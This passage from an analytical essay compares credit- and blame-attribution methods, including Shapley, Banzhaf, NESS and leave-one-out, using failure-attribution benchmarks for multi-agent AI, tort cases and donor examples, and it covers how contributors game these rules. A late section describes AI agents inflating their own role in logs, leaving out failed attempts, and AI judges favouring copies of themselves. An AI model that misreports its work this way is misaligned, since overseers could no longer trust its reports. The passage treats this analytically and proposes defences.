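*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, from March 2026, argues that the problem is the demand for a single answer. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought helped cause the failure. Of the marked steps, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. In one illustration, an analyst objects that an agent wrote code before searching the web, while another considers that a reasonable way to start. They judge the agent against different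 baselines because they disagree about what it should have done instead.

The benchmark therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them. A model reads each run three times, and the benchmark ranks the steps by how often the model chose them. The score is 1 if the steps with the most expert support are at the top of the model's ranking, and lower the further down they are.

| Ranking by | Teams designed by people | Teams assembled by a program |
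| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Best mixture of three models | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Each model in a mixture read the run once, so the improvement came from combining different models rather than from extra readings. Increasing Claude Sonnet 4.5's readings from three to ten raised its score by only 0.02 to 0.03.

The paper goes too far in concluding that models seemed bad at failure attribution because of how earlier benchmarks scored them, and not because they lacked the ability. Its scoring differed from that of the earlier benchmarks, but so did its runs and models. Guo and colleagues kept the single labels of Who&When and gave a newer model the whole log. The model found the labelled step in half of the runs with program-assembled teams, whereas always naming the first step would have found it in 16%. Better models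 therefore account for at least some of the improvement.

Experts also agree much more in some studies. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators looked for the critical error in 486 failed runs. Their agreement was 0.91 for customer-service tasks and 0.67 for longer programming tasks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports 0.93 when people sorted failed programming runs into types, such as a mistake by the agent or a defect in the task. The best model reached 0.83 agreement with people when it had access to a working copy of the software. The experts in the March benchmark had a looser task, in which they could mark as many steps as they liked and nobody told them what a correct run should look like.

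High agreement on one critical error doesn't mean it was the only error. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that a run may contain poor steps besides the one marked decisive, and Naagarajan and Streif found more than one annotated error in 81% of the runs in the TRAIL collection.

Reruns could settle part of the dispute. If one expert blames the decision to write code and another blames a later misreading of its output, a developer can correct each mistake separately and rerun the system several times. If only the second correction ever prevents the failure, the first expert was wrong to call the decision a but-for cause. If either correction prevents it, both experts identified a but-for cause, and more reruns won't show which one deserves the label.

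## Why the methods disagree on the same case

More evidence would not settle the patch case. We already have all eight values of v, and the methods still give five different answers.

| Method | A | B | C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal split among NESS causes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Shapley value, average attributable fraction | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
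| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |

Every method gives A at least as much credit as B or C, and gives B and C equal credit. If the software's owner only wants to know whose absence would have mattered most, any method except the equal split will show that. The disagreement matters more when there is money to divide. Out of $10,000, B gets nothing under leave-one-out, $1,667 under the Shapley value and $3,333 under the equal split.

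Each figure is calculated correctly, but the methods differ in what they compare and what they count. The best choice depends on whether the goal is to compensate a victim, reward contributors, prevent a repeat or diagnose what happened.

### Which imagined worlds to compare

B's patch matters only when B joins A alone, and the methods weigh that set differently. Leave-one-out gives it no weight, the Shapley value gives it 1/6, and the Banzhaf value gives it 1/4. Under NESS, one such set is enough to make B a cause. The degree of responsibility depends on how many changes from what actually happened are needed to reach that set.

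*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) compares four of these measures on recommender systems. Its system merges suggestions from nine programs, ranks the results and shows the user the top ten. For one user, the film *Mary Poppins* came 15th. One of the programs had never suggested it, and switching off that program alone left the film out of the top ten. Switching off three others also left it out, but then switching off this one as well moved the film up to sixth. The program had been supporting competing films. The program's degree of responsibility for the film's absence is 1/4, because three other changes had to come first.

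Across 258,809 cases from three datasets, leave-one-out found 0.36% to 7.45% of the instances in which a component had some responsibility. Shapley and Banzhaf scores did much better, correlating at 0.85 to 0.97 with the degree of responsibility. But when an item was missing from the list and at least one component was responsible, the component with the highest Shapley score was responsible only 25% to 61% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that average scores cannot replace a judgment about a single case.

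That conclusion is right, but their test makes the Shapley value look worse than it is. They ranked components by the size of the score and ignored its sign, so a component that helped the film could come first. An item is missing both when every component is on and when every component is off, so the signed scores for its absence add up to zero. So if any score is not zero, at least one has the sign of a cause, and every component with that sign meets their definition of responsible. An AI that used the signs could still overlook a component that kept the film out in some configurations and helped it in others, because those effects can cancel.

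An engineer who can change only one component and wants to know what would happen needs leave-one-out. Someone diagnosing why the film was missing needs the wider search, which also produces a pair of runs that others can repeat. Averaging helps when dividing a payment because nobody has to decide which of two substitutes to remove first.

### Whether the shares have to add up

*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* uses lung cancer rates of 0.12% for workers with neither exposure, 0.95% for those who only smoked, 0.67% for those exposed only to asbestos, and 4.51% for those with both. If the rates reflect cause and effect, the workers with both exposures would have had 85% fewer cases if they had never smoked and 79% fewer without the asbestos, which adds up to 164%. The paper's simplest rule assigns 51.77% of the responsibility to smoking, 45.57%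 to asbestos and 2.66% to background factors. These shares are the same as the Shapley shares.

A court or insurer dividing one payment needs shares that add up to 100%, but a doctor advising a young asbestos worker not to start smoking needs the 85% figure, because that is how much lower the worker's risk would be if he didn't smoke.

Dropping the requirement also removes a safeguard against rules that assign almost no credit. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) describes a rule that sets limits like those of the core and then assigns as much blame as they allow, which is typically very little. A rule that gives every agent zero blame satisfies all the paper's other conditions, but it doesn't show what anyone contributed.

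### Whether it matters how the outcome came about

If the maintainer merged B's patch and never used C's, the causal tests that follow each step don't count C as a cause. The Shapley value still gives C 1/6, because v is unchanged. There are several ways to include the missing history in the Shapley calculation.

| What we change | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
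| We count the days the flaw is closed in a 30-day month, and C's patch alone would have closed it a day later | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| We use only the orders in which B arrives before C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| We keep C's patch unused in every imagined world | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Adding the timing barely changes the shares, since C's patch would have done nearly as much good as B's. Restricting the orders, as we did earlier by putting A first, moves all of C's credit to B. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes a more general form of this method that weights the orders. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), this form gives up the symmetry axiom and keeps the others. Keeping C's patch unused also removes C's credit, but it makes B as indispensable as A. Like the degree of responsibility, it assumes the maintainer would ignore C's patch even if it were the only one available,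 so restricting the orders seems better here.

The weights can favour early or late causes. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) notes that one might want to give shared credit to either root causes or immediate ones. Online advertisers often use an extreme version of the second option, giving all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked, even if an earlier one prompted the search. The weights can also give misleading results when a model infers causes from effects, such as a disease from its symptoms. *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows that a symptom's credit can then depend on whether the model includes another variable between it and the disease.

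Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, give a case in which the actual course of events reverses the answer. A doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, and a nurse carelessly fails to give it. The patient survives but gets worse for lack of treatment. Suppose death counts as a loss of 10 and the setback as a loss of 1. The doctor's mistake alone would have cost 10, the nurse's alone 1, and the two together cost 1. The Shapley shares are

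doctor: ½ × 10 + ½ × (1 − 1) = 5
nurse: ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − 10) = −4.

The nurse cannot owe a negative amount and the loss is only 1, so the doctor would pay 1 and the nurse nothing. Under NESS, the nurse is liable for the whole setback and the doctor for none of it, because this particular injury would not have happened without the nurse's omission.

NESS explains the setback better, but a hospital that relied only on that explanation would miss the more dangerous mistake. To prevent deaths, it needs to know what would have happened if the nurse had followed the prescription. Similarly, an owner who wants programmers to keep writing backups has a reason to pay C something, even if B alone gets a bounty for closing the flaw.

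### The baseline

In another example from Lando and Schweizer, two firms pollute, and the harm equals the square of their total emissions. The first firm emits 15 units and the second 25, so the harm is 40², or 1,600. The law allows each firm 10 units.

| Baseline | Harm to divide | First firm's Shapley share | Second firm's Shapley share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each firm emits its lawful 10 units | 1,200 | 300 | 900 |
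| Neither firm emits anything | 1,600 | 600 | 1,000 |

With lawful emissions as the baseline, the first firm's excess adds 225 to the harm if the second firm obeys the law and 375 if it doesn't, which averages 300. With zero as the baseline, the first firm adds 225 if the second is idle and 975 if it emits 25 units, which averages 600. Moving the baseline from lawful emissions to zero doubles the harm attributed to the first firm but raises the harm attributed to the second by only a ninth. With this harm function, the shares are proportional to each firm's emissions above the baseline, which are 5 and 15 units in the first row and 15 and 25 in the second.

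Under the lawful baseline, the victim bears 400 of the harm. That is normal in a negligence claim, where courts ask what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. In an example from the Restatement, Ken is driving at 57 miles per hour where the limit is 50 when he hits Melanie. He is liable for speeding only if he would have missed her, or hurt her less, at 50.

The choice of baseline sometimes depends on what can be estimated. Suppose nobody can estimate the harm that would have occurred if the first firm had emitted exactly 10 units. Lando and Schweizer suggest that a court might then compare the actual harm with the harm if that firm had emitted nothing, which raises the firm's but-for contribution from 375 to 975. If the court can't estimate that either, it might treat the firm as a cause of all 1,600. An AI that changes the baseline for this reason should say so, because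 otherwise the firm's contribution would appear to have grown.

Lawful conduct is usually the right baseline for compensation, but not for every purpose. A regulator deciding whether to close both firms needs to know how much harm they cause compared with no emissions. Rewards make more sense when we measure them against what the contributors would otherwise have done, as with the researcher who would have reported the flaw on Friday anyway. In public health, a baseline of zero can be meaningless. Ferguson and O'Connell give the example of body mass index, since nobody can have an index of zero and a very low one may be as harmful as a high one.

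For diagnosis, the obvious baseline is the part working properly or switched off, but someone also has to specify how the rest of the system would respond. In their study of recommenders, Li and colleagues have the reviewer specify both before calculating anything. They tested three ways of merging suggestions from several programs. Any two agreed at least 97.6% of the time on whether an item appeared in the top ten. But for items that both left out, the sets of responsible programs overlapped by only 46% to 79%, so two systems that behave almost identically can need different repairs.

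### Who counts as one contributor

Suppose B and C work for the same company, and we count the company as a single contributor. Its leave-one-out credit is 1, although B and C each had 0 when counted separately. Its Shapley value rises from a combined 1/3 to 1/2, while its share under the equal split falls from 2/3 to 1/2. These figures change even though nobody has behaved differently or tried to cheat. If the owner pays invoices from companies, it makes sense to count the company as one contributor, but a manager deciding whom to promote needs separate figures for B and C.

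We also have to decide which causes to count as contributors and which to treat as background. In *Cook v. Minneapolis*, an early American case that Lando and Schweizer discuss, a railway's negligent fire and a fire of unknown origin together destroyed a property. The court held that the railway would owe full damages if someone's negligence had started the other fire, and nothing if its origin was innocent. If we treat the second fire as background, the property would have burned anyway, so the railway's fire adds nothing. If we treat it as a contributor, the Shapley value gives each fire half. Courts have often departed from the rule about innocent fires and held defendants liable even when the other cause was nobody's fault.

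Background factors can also receive a separate share of the credit. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* applies four rules to workers who were exposed to both risk factors and developed lung cancer.

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exposures that played an active part share equally | 51.77% | 45.57% | 2.66% |
| Background factors always take a share | 32.55% | 30.07% | 37.38% |
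| The rule favours blaming smoking | 61.15–62.37% | 35.23–36.45% | 2.39% |
| The rule favours blaming the workplace | 40.20–41.42% | 56.19–57.41% | 2.39% |

All four rows use the same cancer rates. The second rule assigns 40% to background factors even when a worker's cancer needed both exposures. The paper justifies this by noting that courts may want to take account of age, illness or an unhealthy lifestyle. If the background share falls on the patient, she bears 37% of the loss under the second rule and less than 3% under the first. Cancer statistics can't determine which rule to use, and the paper leaves that choice to whoever decides the case.

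Someone diagnosing a disease should include age and genes, because they help to explain it. Someone planning prevention can leave out causes that no policy can change. An owner dividing a reward for fixing a flaw can also leave out causes that cannot receive money, such as the electricity supply, even though the flaw would not have been fixed without it.

### One case or a whole population

The 51.77% for smoking is an average over many workers. Under the rule that produced it, smoking gets all the responsibility for a worker's cancer if it was the only exposure that mattered, half if the cancer needed both exposures or if either was enough, and none otherwise. No worker therefore has a share of 51.77%. The data imply that between 67% and 79% of these cancers needed both exposures, but nobody can tell which ones.

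The average is exact even though that range is wide. Suppose we add one worker to the estimated number for whom either exposure was enough. To fit the same four rates, we must also add one who needed both, and remove one whose cancer depended only on smoking and one whose cancer depended only on asbestos. Smoking gains half the credit for each of the two added workers and loses full credit for one removed worker, so its total stays the same. Under the two rules that favour blaming one exposure, these changes don't cancel, so their rows contain ranges.

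An insurer that pays thousands of these claims can use the average and get the total right, even if it is wrong about most individual workers. An average can also work for dividing an annual bonus. If A and B together fixed half of the year's flaws without C, and all three people worked on the other half as in the patch case, the average Shapley shares are 7/12 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/12 for C. Those would be reasonable shares of the bonus, but they would not be the right shares of credit for any one flaw.

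Questions about prevention also concern populations, but they require different fractions. Ferguson and O'Connell recommend the ordinary attributable fraction for ranking risk factors as targets. If a health ministry plans to reduce smoking first and high blood pressure second, it needs the sequential fractions for that order.

A court usually has to decide a single case. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), the claimant had mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, after exposure to it at work and in the general environment. The exposure at work had raised the risk by about 18%, so it would account for about 15% of cases among people with both exposures. The UK Supreme Court still assigned full responsibility to the exposure at work, because it had "materially increased the risk". A regulator estimating how many cancers such workplaces cause would need the 15% figure.

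## How contributors respond to a credit rule and how they game it

People who know in advance how someone will divide the credit may act differently. Honest contributors may take less care or put their money into a different project. Others may try to get a larger share without contributing more.

### When but-for liability leaves everyone careless

Lando and Schweizer imagine two firms on a river. Each can pollute it or pay 49 to avoid doing so. If only one firm pollutes, 70 fish die, and if both do, 100 die. Each fish is worth 1. The total cost is lowest when both firms pay, which costs 98 and saves all the fish.

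Under the but-for test, a firm that pollutes owes only for the fish that would have lived if it had taken care.

| What the other firm does | Cost of taking care | But-for bill for polluting | Shapley bill for polluting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes care | 49 | 70 | 70 |
| Pollutes | 49 | 30 | 50 |

A firm that expects the other to take care will take care too, because polluting would cost it 70. But a firm that expects the other to pollute will pollute too, because most of the fish would die anyway and its bill would be only 30. The two firms then pay a total of 60 for 100 of harm. Neither firm can save money by changing its behaviour alone in either situation, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria.

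In 1980, Shavell proved that the but-for test always allows an equilibrium in which everyone takes proper care. Economists therefore usually thought that overlapping causes gave courts no reason to abandon the test. Lando and Schweizer accept the proof but show that a second, careless equilibrium can also exist when the amounts of harm each firm adds to the other's add up to less than the total harm. In this example, the firms would even prefer the careless equilibrium, since each pays 30 instead of 49.

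The Shapley value removes the equilibrium in which both firms are careless. When both pollute, each owes 50, the average of 70 and 30, so taking care is cheaper by 1. NESS also removes this equilibrium. At least one firm is a NESS cause of each fish's death, so the firms together owe the full 100 if the victim can recover for every fish.

Both rules work because of what Lando and Schweizer call the compensation principle. Suppose that careful firms owe nothing and careless firms together owe at least the whole loss. A firm is content to pollute only if its bill is at most 49. If both pollute, they owe 100 together, so at least one owes more than 49 and prefers to take care. The other then faces a bill of 70 and takes care as well.

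This argument holds however the court divides the 100. If the first firm owed 60 and the second 40, the first would take care, and then the second would too. An equal split would therefore have the same effect here as the Shapley value, so anyone who prefers the Shapley value needs another reason. Lando and Schweizer's reasons include its axioms and its ability to distinguish larger contributions from smaller ones.

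Lando and Schweizer's result applies to people who act without knowing what the others have done. If one firm acts first and the other can see what it did, they suggest that making the first firm liable may be enough. The careless equilibrium is also less likely with rare accidents, because two people's carelessness will seldom cause harm at the same moment, but it is more of a concern with steady pollution. They cite experiments with a similar game in which most people first made the choice that corresponds to carelessness and moved away from it only over repeated rounds.

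### Impact or share: a dispute among donors

Donors have a similar problem with good outcomes. Many of them count their *counterfactual impact*, which is another name for the leave-one-out measure. Alice and Bob both chose the joint project over separate projects that would have done more good, because each could claim the joint project's whole value. Sempere adds that Alice could wait until Bob had given his money, then complete the project and count all of its value as her own.

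Similar double counting can arise in an example from *Revisiting leverage* (2018), which explains how the charity evaluator GiveWell treats money from other funders. A charity spends $5,000 distributing a pill and causes a government to spend another $5,000 on it. Together they save 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250 lives, so GiveWell credits the charity with the other 750, at about $6.67 each.

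If the charity could have saved nobody without the government, the government can claim all 1,000 lives. Added to the charity's claim of 750, that makes 1,750. The Shapley value gives the charity 375 and the government 625.

But 375 is the wrong figure for a donor deciding whether to give the charity its $5,000. Suppose another charity could save 500 people with the same money, without affecting anyone else's spending. A donor who compared 375 with 500 would choose the second charity, and 250 more people would die.

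*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* accuses funders of claiming too much credit for themselves. A discussion of the essay produced a case in which the two measures differ more sharply. Three teams could each try to develop a vaccine. Each attempt costs 2 and has an independent 50% chance of success, and having at least one vaccine is worth 8.

| Other teams that try | Net value if this team stays out | Net value if this team tries | Difference |
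| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| One | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | −1 |

A team's Shapley value is the average of the three differences, which is 1/3. If all three teams try because their shares are positive, the net value is 1, although one or two teams would have produced 2. A team that knew the other two were trying could see from the last row that it should stay out, but the Shapley value averages that row with two others that the team knows don't apply.

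Counterfactual reasoning can do even worse when the teams have to guess what the others will do. If each assumes that the other two will try, all three stay out and there is no vaccine. The best solution is for the teams to agree that one or two of them will try, which doesn't require calculating anyone's credit. In the discussion, the essay's author accepted that Shapley values were the wrong tool for choosing what to fund, but maintained that large funders respond to each other's decisions year after year, so none can treat the others' plans as fixed.

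*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* argues that apparent counterexamples to counterfactual reasoning disappear if people work out the counterfactuals carefully. In one example, four people can save 100 lives if they all work together, or 50 each if they work separately. If each is certain that the other three will join the group regardless, joining saves 100 lives instead of 50, which the post calls the correct verdict. It is correct for each person, but if all four reason this way, they save 100 people when they could have saved 200. As with the two polluting firms, none of them can improve the outcome alone.

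Agreeing on a plan requires people to reveal what they intend to do, and counterfactual reasoning can discourage that. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) discusses a dilemma that GiveWell described in 2014. A donor told GiveWell they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6 million, while the donor wanted it to have up to $8 million. If GiveWell took the gift into account, it would recommend that other people give $1 million less, and SCI would end up with about $6 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have had about $7 million.

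Sempere's solution divides the gain from cooperating equally, after accounting for what each side could otherwise have done with its money. This removes some of the reward for secrecy, but it depends on knowing the donor's alternatives, which the donor can misrepresent. GiveWell has to make similar guesses about other funders. It uses a best guess, such as 20%, because it has to make a decision, and it agrees that these estimates are very uncertain (GiveWell, 2024). A funder who wanted GiveWell to pay for more of a programme could try to influence that guess by seeming less willing to pay.

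Shares are more useful for dividing credit after everyone has acted, or for deciding in advance how to split a cost. But once money depends on the shares, people have a reason to change the list of contributors.

### Splitting one contribution into several

*False-name manipulation* means raising one's total credit by appearing as several contributors. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, illustrate it with two data providers whose data have value only when combined. The Shapley value gives each provider 1/2 of the credit. If the first provider splits its data between two accounts, and all three sets are still necessary, each account gets 1/3. The first provider now gets 2/3 of the credit for the same data.

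This example proves that exact Shapley shares cannot resist false names. A rule that always gives the Shapley value must give the first provider 1/2 before the split and each of the three accounts 1/3 after it, so it rewards the split. The proof does not rule out rules that use other evidence, such as who owns the accounts.

If n contributors are all necessary and one of them splits into k, that contributor's share goes from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). The new share divided by the old one is

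nk / (n + k − 1).

If one of the two providers splits in two, its combined share rises by a factor of 4/3. With ten necessary contributors, the factor is 20/11, so the share nearly doubles.

Each additional account is worth less than the one before. For the first provider, a second account adds 1/6 of the total, a third adds 1/12 and a fourth adds 1/20. If the two providers share $10,000 and each additional account costs $600 to set up, the first provider does best with three accounts. A modest fee or identity check can therefore limit the splitting without stopping it.

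In the patch case, A could use one account to report where the flaw is and another to report how to trigger it, so that writing a patch requires both reports. A's combined share then rises from 2/3 to 5/6. Out of a $10,000 reward, A gets $8,333 instead of $6,667, while B and C fall from $1,667 to $833 each. A gains because the finding is complete only when the later of the two accounts arrives. A programmer is more likely to have arrived by then, so A completes the fix in more of the possible orders of arrival.

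Sempere writes that the Shapley value gives agents a reason to split up as much as possible, which is true of A but not of everyone. If B divided the patch into two halves, each useless without the other, B's total would stay at 1/6 and C's share would rise to 1/4. B and C do better by merging, as we saw when we counted their company as a single contributor.

A contributor can also become necessary while doing very little. Sempere imagines an altruistic project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter hears about it and calls Anna, who supplies all the money and time. In another version, Pamela makes the call and splits the money and hours with Anna. If the project could not have happened without the call, the Shapley value gives the caller half the credit in both versions. Similarly, if a manager insisted on approving every patch, A's share of the credit for closing the flaw would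 fall from 2/3 to 5/12, and the manager would also get 5/12.

### Copying a contribution

Contributors who can replace each other may gain by copying their work instead of splitting it. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) study outcomes with diminishing returns, where a contributor adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. They prove that adding copies then never lowers a contributor's total Shapley value and often raises it.

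The patch case has diminishing returns if we take A's finding as given and divide the credit only between B and C. Suppose B submits the same patch under several names.

| Times B submits the patch | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Banzhaf value, scaled to add up to 1 | Leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Twice | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Three times | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 0 |

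Under the Shapley value, only the first patch to arrive changes anything, and the more copies B has, the more likely it is that one of them comes first. In an example from Han and colleagues, a contributor adds 3 when alone, 2 on average with one other person, and 1 with two others. The contributor's Shapley value is 2, but adding one copy raises it to 7/3. As the number of copies grows, it approaches 3, the contributor's value when alone.

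The Banzhaf value gives a patch credit only for the sets in which every other patch is missing. Each new copy doubles the number of sets, so it halves each patch's credit. Two copies with half the credit each get the same total credit as the original, and three copies with a quarter each get three quarters of it.

However, this works only if we leave the Banzhaf figures unscaled, and then they may not add up to the outcome. An owner dividing a fixed reward would have to scale them, and copying would then gain a contributor exactly as much as it does under the Shapley value. Scaling can also reward splitting. When the finding is split in two, A's unscaled Banzhaf value stays at 3/4, but A's scaled share rises from 3/5 to 3/4. Burnat and Davidson warn that scaling can even turn a loss from splitting into a gain.

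Leave-one-out never rewards a copy. If B had written the only patch, submitting it twice would cut B's credit from 1 to 0, because neither copy would make a difference. But it also gives B a strong reason to stop C from helping. In the full patch case, B gets nothing if C also writes a patch and full credit if C doesn't. The Shapley value gives B a weaker reason, since B's share rises from 1/6 to 1/2 without C. An owner who wants backups should worry about contributors blocking each other at least as much as about copies.

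Copying doesn't always increase the copier's share under the Shapley value either. If we count A as a contributor again, a second copy from B leaves B's total at 1/6. It shifts credit from C to A, so C's share falls from 1/6 to 1/12 and A's rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

### Grouping contributions by evidence

Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to stop treating every account as a separate contributor. Their method has five steps:

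1. Compare the submitted items for signs of a common origin, such as similar content or matching source records.
2. Put items that match, directly or through a chain of other matches, into one group.
3. Replace each group with a standard version, for example by keeping only one of several identical items.
4. Calculate the Shapley value of each group.
5. Divide each group's credit among the accounts that contributed to it.

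They tested this on a simulated market in which eight providers each supplied 60 training examples for a classifier. The table shows the cheating provider's total payment divided by what it would have received by acting honestly, averaged over 50 runs. A figure of 1 means cheating made no difference to the payment.

| Manipulation | Shapley value for each account | Grouping by similar content | Grouping with ownership known |
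| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean split between three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies in additional accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Slightly altered copies in additional accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Grouping removed the gain from copying, but it didn't stop providers from splitting their data between accounts without repeating anything. Items split this way don't resemble each other more than anyone else's do, so to detect the split a market needs evidence about the accounts, such as identity checks, licence records or patterns of behaviour. Even that evidence may be hard to interpret, because two accounts with identical data could belong to one person or to two people who found the same thing independently.

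With eight providers and three accounts, the formula for splitting predicts a gain of 24/10, or 2.4, but the measured gain in the table was 1.60. The formula assumes that every provider is necessary, while in this market a classifier could still learn something without one of them. The formula is therefore better for judging when providers will be tempted to split than for forecasting how much they will gain.

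The altered copies were also fairly crude, since Burnat and Davidson made them by adding small amounts of random noise. Someone who used a language model to rewrite every document might be much harder to catch. A looser similarity threshold might catch them, but it also starts to group honest providers together. In the simulated market, loosening the threshold raised the gain from a clean split to 1.84, which is worse than not grouping at all.

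A cheat can gain credit by opening more accounts if each group's credit is split equally between accounts. In a group with an honest provider who has one account, the cheat gets 1/2 of the credit with one account and 3/4 with three. In one test, dividing the credit according to the number of distinct items from each account more than halved the damage from wrong groupings. The right threshold for grouping items also varied with the kind of data. A strict threshold worked for a set of photographs but missed altered copies in a set of news articles.

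Another way to deal with clean splits works if everyone agrees on what the individual items are. Burnat and Davidson describe a 2025 method that Lee and colleagues devised against *shell-company attacks*, in which a company inflates the value of its data by dividing it among subsidiaries. The method calculates a Shapley value for every item and adds up the values for each company, so moving items between subsidiaries doesn't change the company's total. It does not stop a company from adding copies, so Burnat and Davidson suggest grouping the copies first.

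The amount of computation becomes large when there are many distinct items. In cases like the patch, there is also no agreed list of items, since A could accurately describe the work as one finding or two.

### Overstating what a contribution is worth

Contributors can also get more credit under their own names by exaggerating the value of their work. Burnat and Davidson cite 2025 work by Zheng and colleagues on participants who do this when several organisations train a model together. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out were all vulnerable to this.

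None of these formulas can correct a false v(S). If C's patch has an even chance of working, but C convinces the AI that it is certain to work, C's share doubles from 1/12 to 1/6. Grouping similar contributions would not help, because C has one account and one patch.

### Escaping blame

When the outcome is bad, contributors want smaller shares, and the but-for test gives them smaller shares when others also contribute to the harm. In Lando and Schweizer's example, a firm that pollutes the river alone owes 70. Suppose its owner opens a second polluting plant and registers it as a separate company. Each company now owes 30, so the owner's total bill falls to 60 while the harm rises to 100. A court that knew about the common ownership could make the companies pay the full 100. Lando and Schweizer note that courts will treat colluding polluters this way but may not be able to detect the collusion.

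The same trick works on attributable fractions. Suppose dust in a factory causes 100 cases of a disease each year, and none would occur without it. The factory then introduces a solvent that would have caused the same 100 cases alone. Removing only one would now prevent no cases, so each has an attributable fraction of zero. A regulator who examined them one at a time would find no reason to ban either. The average attributable fraction assigns half the cases to each, and removing both would show that the factory is responsible for all 100.

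Contributors with different owners can also benefit when more of them take part. Sempere imagines ten people who each release the same harmful AI model, where the first release does all the damage. Without any one of them, the other nine would still have caused the damage, so each has a but-for share of zero. The Shapley value gives each a tenth. That is a much better answer than zero, but someone planning to release the model would still prefer that nine others release it too. Lando and Schweizer mention that a legal scholar used the term "tort-fest" for harm that attracts more wrongdoers because each newcomer lowers everyone's liability.

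Contributors can also reduce their blame by changing the baseline. In the example where two firms emitted 15 and 25 units and the law allowed each of them 10, under the Shapley value they paid 300 and 900, and the victim bore the remaining 400. If the firms persuaded the government to raise the limit to 15 units each, the first would owe nothing and the second 700. The victim would then bear 900 of the harm, although the firms' emissions had not changed. Both firms would have a reason to lobby for the higher limit.

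Baselines matter in the same way for diseases. If heavy exposure to a dust triples workers' risk, the excess fraction among them is 2/3 compared with no exposure. Suppose the permitted level of dust already doubles the risk. An industry that persuaded a health agency to use the permitted level as its baseline would cut the fraction to 1/3. Both figures could be accurate, so a reader would have to notice which baseline the agency had chosen, because checking the arithmetic would not reveal the change.

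Defendants often have the best evidence about what would have happened at the baseline. As Lando and Schweizer read it, the Restatement requires a negligent party to produce evidence for dividing the damages, and treats that party as the cause of the full amount if it can't. This gives firms a reason to keep good records. If courts resolved doubts in their favor instead, a firm could reduce the damages it owes by losing its records.

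### Influencing the judge

A contributor may find it easier to influence whoever estimates the value function than to manipulate the list of contributors. Burnat and Davidson mention data providers who choose examples to suit the test that a market uses to measure value. Such data could raise a model's score, and so the provider's payment, without making the model more useful to buyers.

An AI that judges by reading records has a similar weakness, because the contributors often write those records. An AI agent might describe a routine step as the key to the project, leave out a failed attempt, or explain at length why another agent's work was unnecessary. A judge that could not check these statements might accept them. Training could make this worse if developers reward agents according to the credit a judge gives them. That would reinforce whatever raises the credit, including writing more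 persuasive records, even if the agents had no intention to deceive.

Some methods are less exposed to this than others. SHARP, for example, masks each worker's reply in turn, so a worker gains nothing by praising its own work unless the praise changes the final answer. A judge that only reads the log has no such protection. Records that the agents cannot edit, such as the commands they ran and the results, would be safer evidence.

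The judge may also be biased without anyone trying to influence it. Language models that grade text tend to favour their own writing, and an AI that divides credit could similarly favour contributions from copies of itself. Suppose B and C are AI agents whose patches both work, and C runs on the same model as the judge. If the judge is certain that C's patch works but gives B's only a 50% chance of working, C gets four times as much credit as B under the Shapley value.

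Removing the agents' names would help only if the judge could not recognise the style. A judge built on a different model from either agent's would have less reason to favour one, though it might still prefer writing that resembled its own. The judge can avoid the problem with patches by running both. It may have nothing to run when two agents each suggest a direction for a research project and the team follows only one.

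## How an AI's division of credit could be validated

Suppose an AI gives A 60% of the credit for the patch and B and C 20% each. Those shares are correct under Braham and van Hees's count of sufficient sets. If the AI says it used the Shapley value, the shares are wrong, because A should get 67%. If C's patch would not have worked, the shares are wrong under both rules, because A and B should get half each and C nothing.

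### Three things to check

Experiments can test the part of an AI's division of credit that predicts what would have happened if the contributions had been different. The software's owner can install C's patch alone and see whether it closes the flaw. Developers run the same kind of test when they retrain a model without some of its data. Where nobody can rerun events, as with RWE's emissions, the evidence has to come from similar predictions that someone could test. If an AI gave each of a hundred such predictions a 70% chance, about seventy should have come true.

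Another program can check the arithmetic without any evidence about the world, by recomputing the shares from the AI's eight values of v and the name of its rule. This check is possible only if the AI states those values, which a language model doesn't do when it goes straight from a description of the case to "60%, 20%, 20%".

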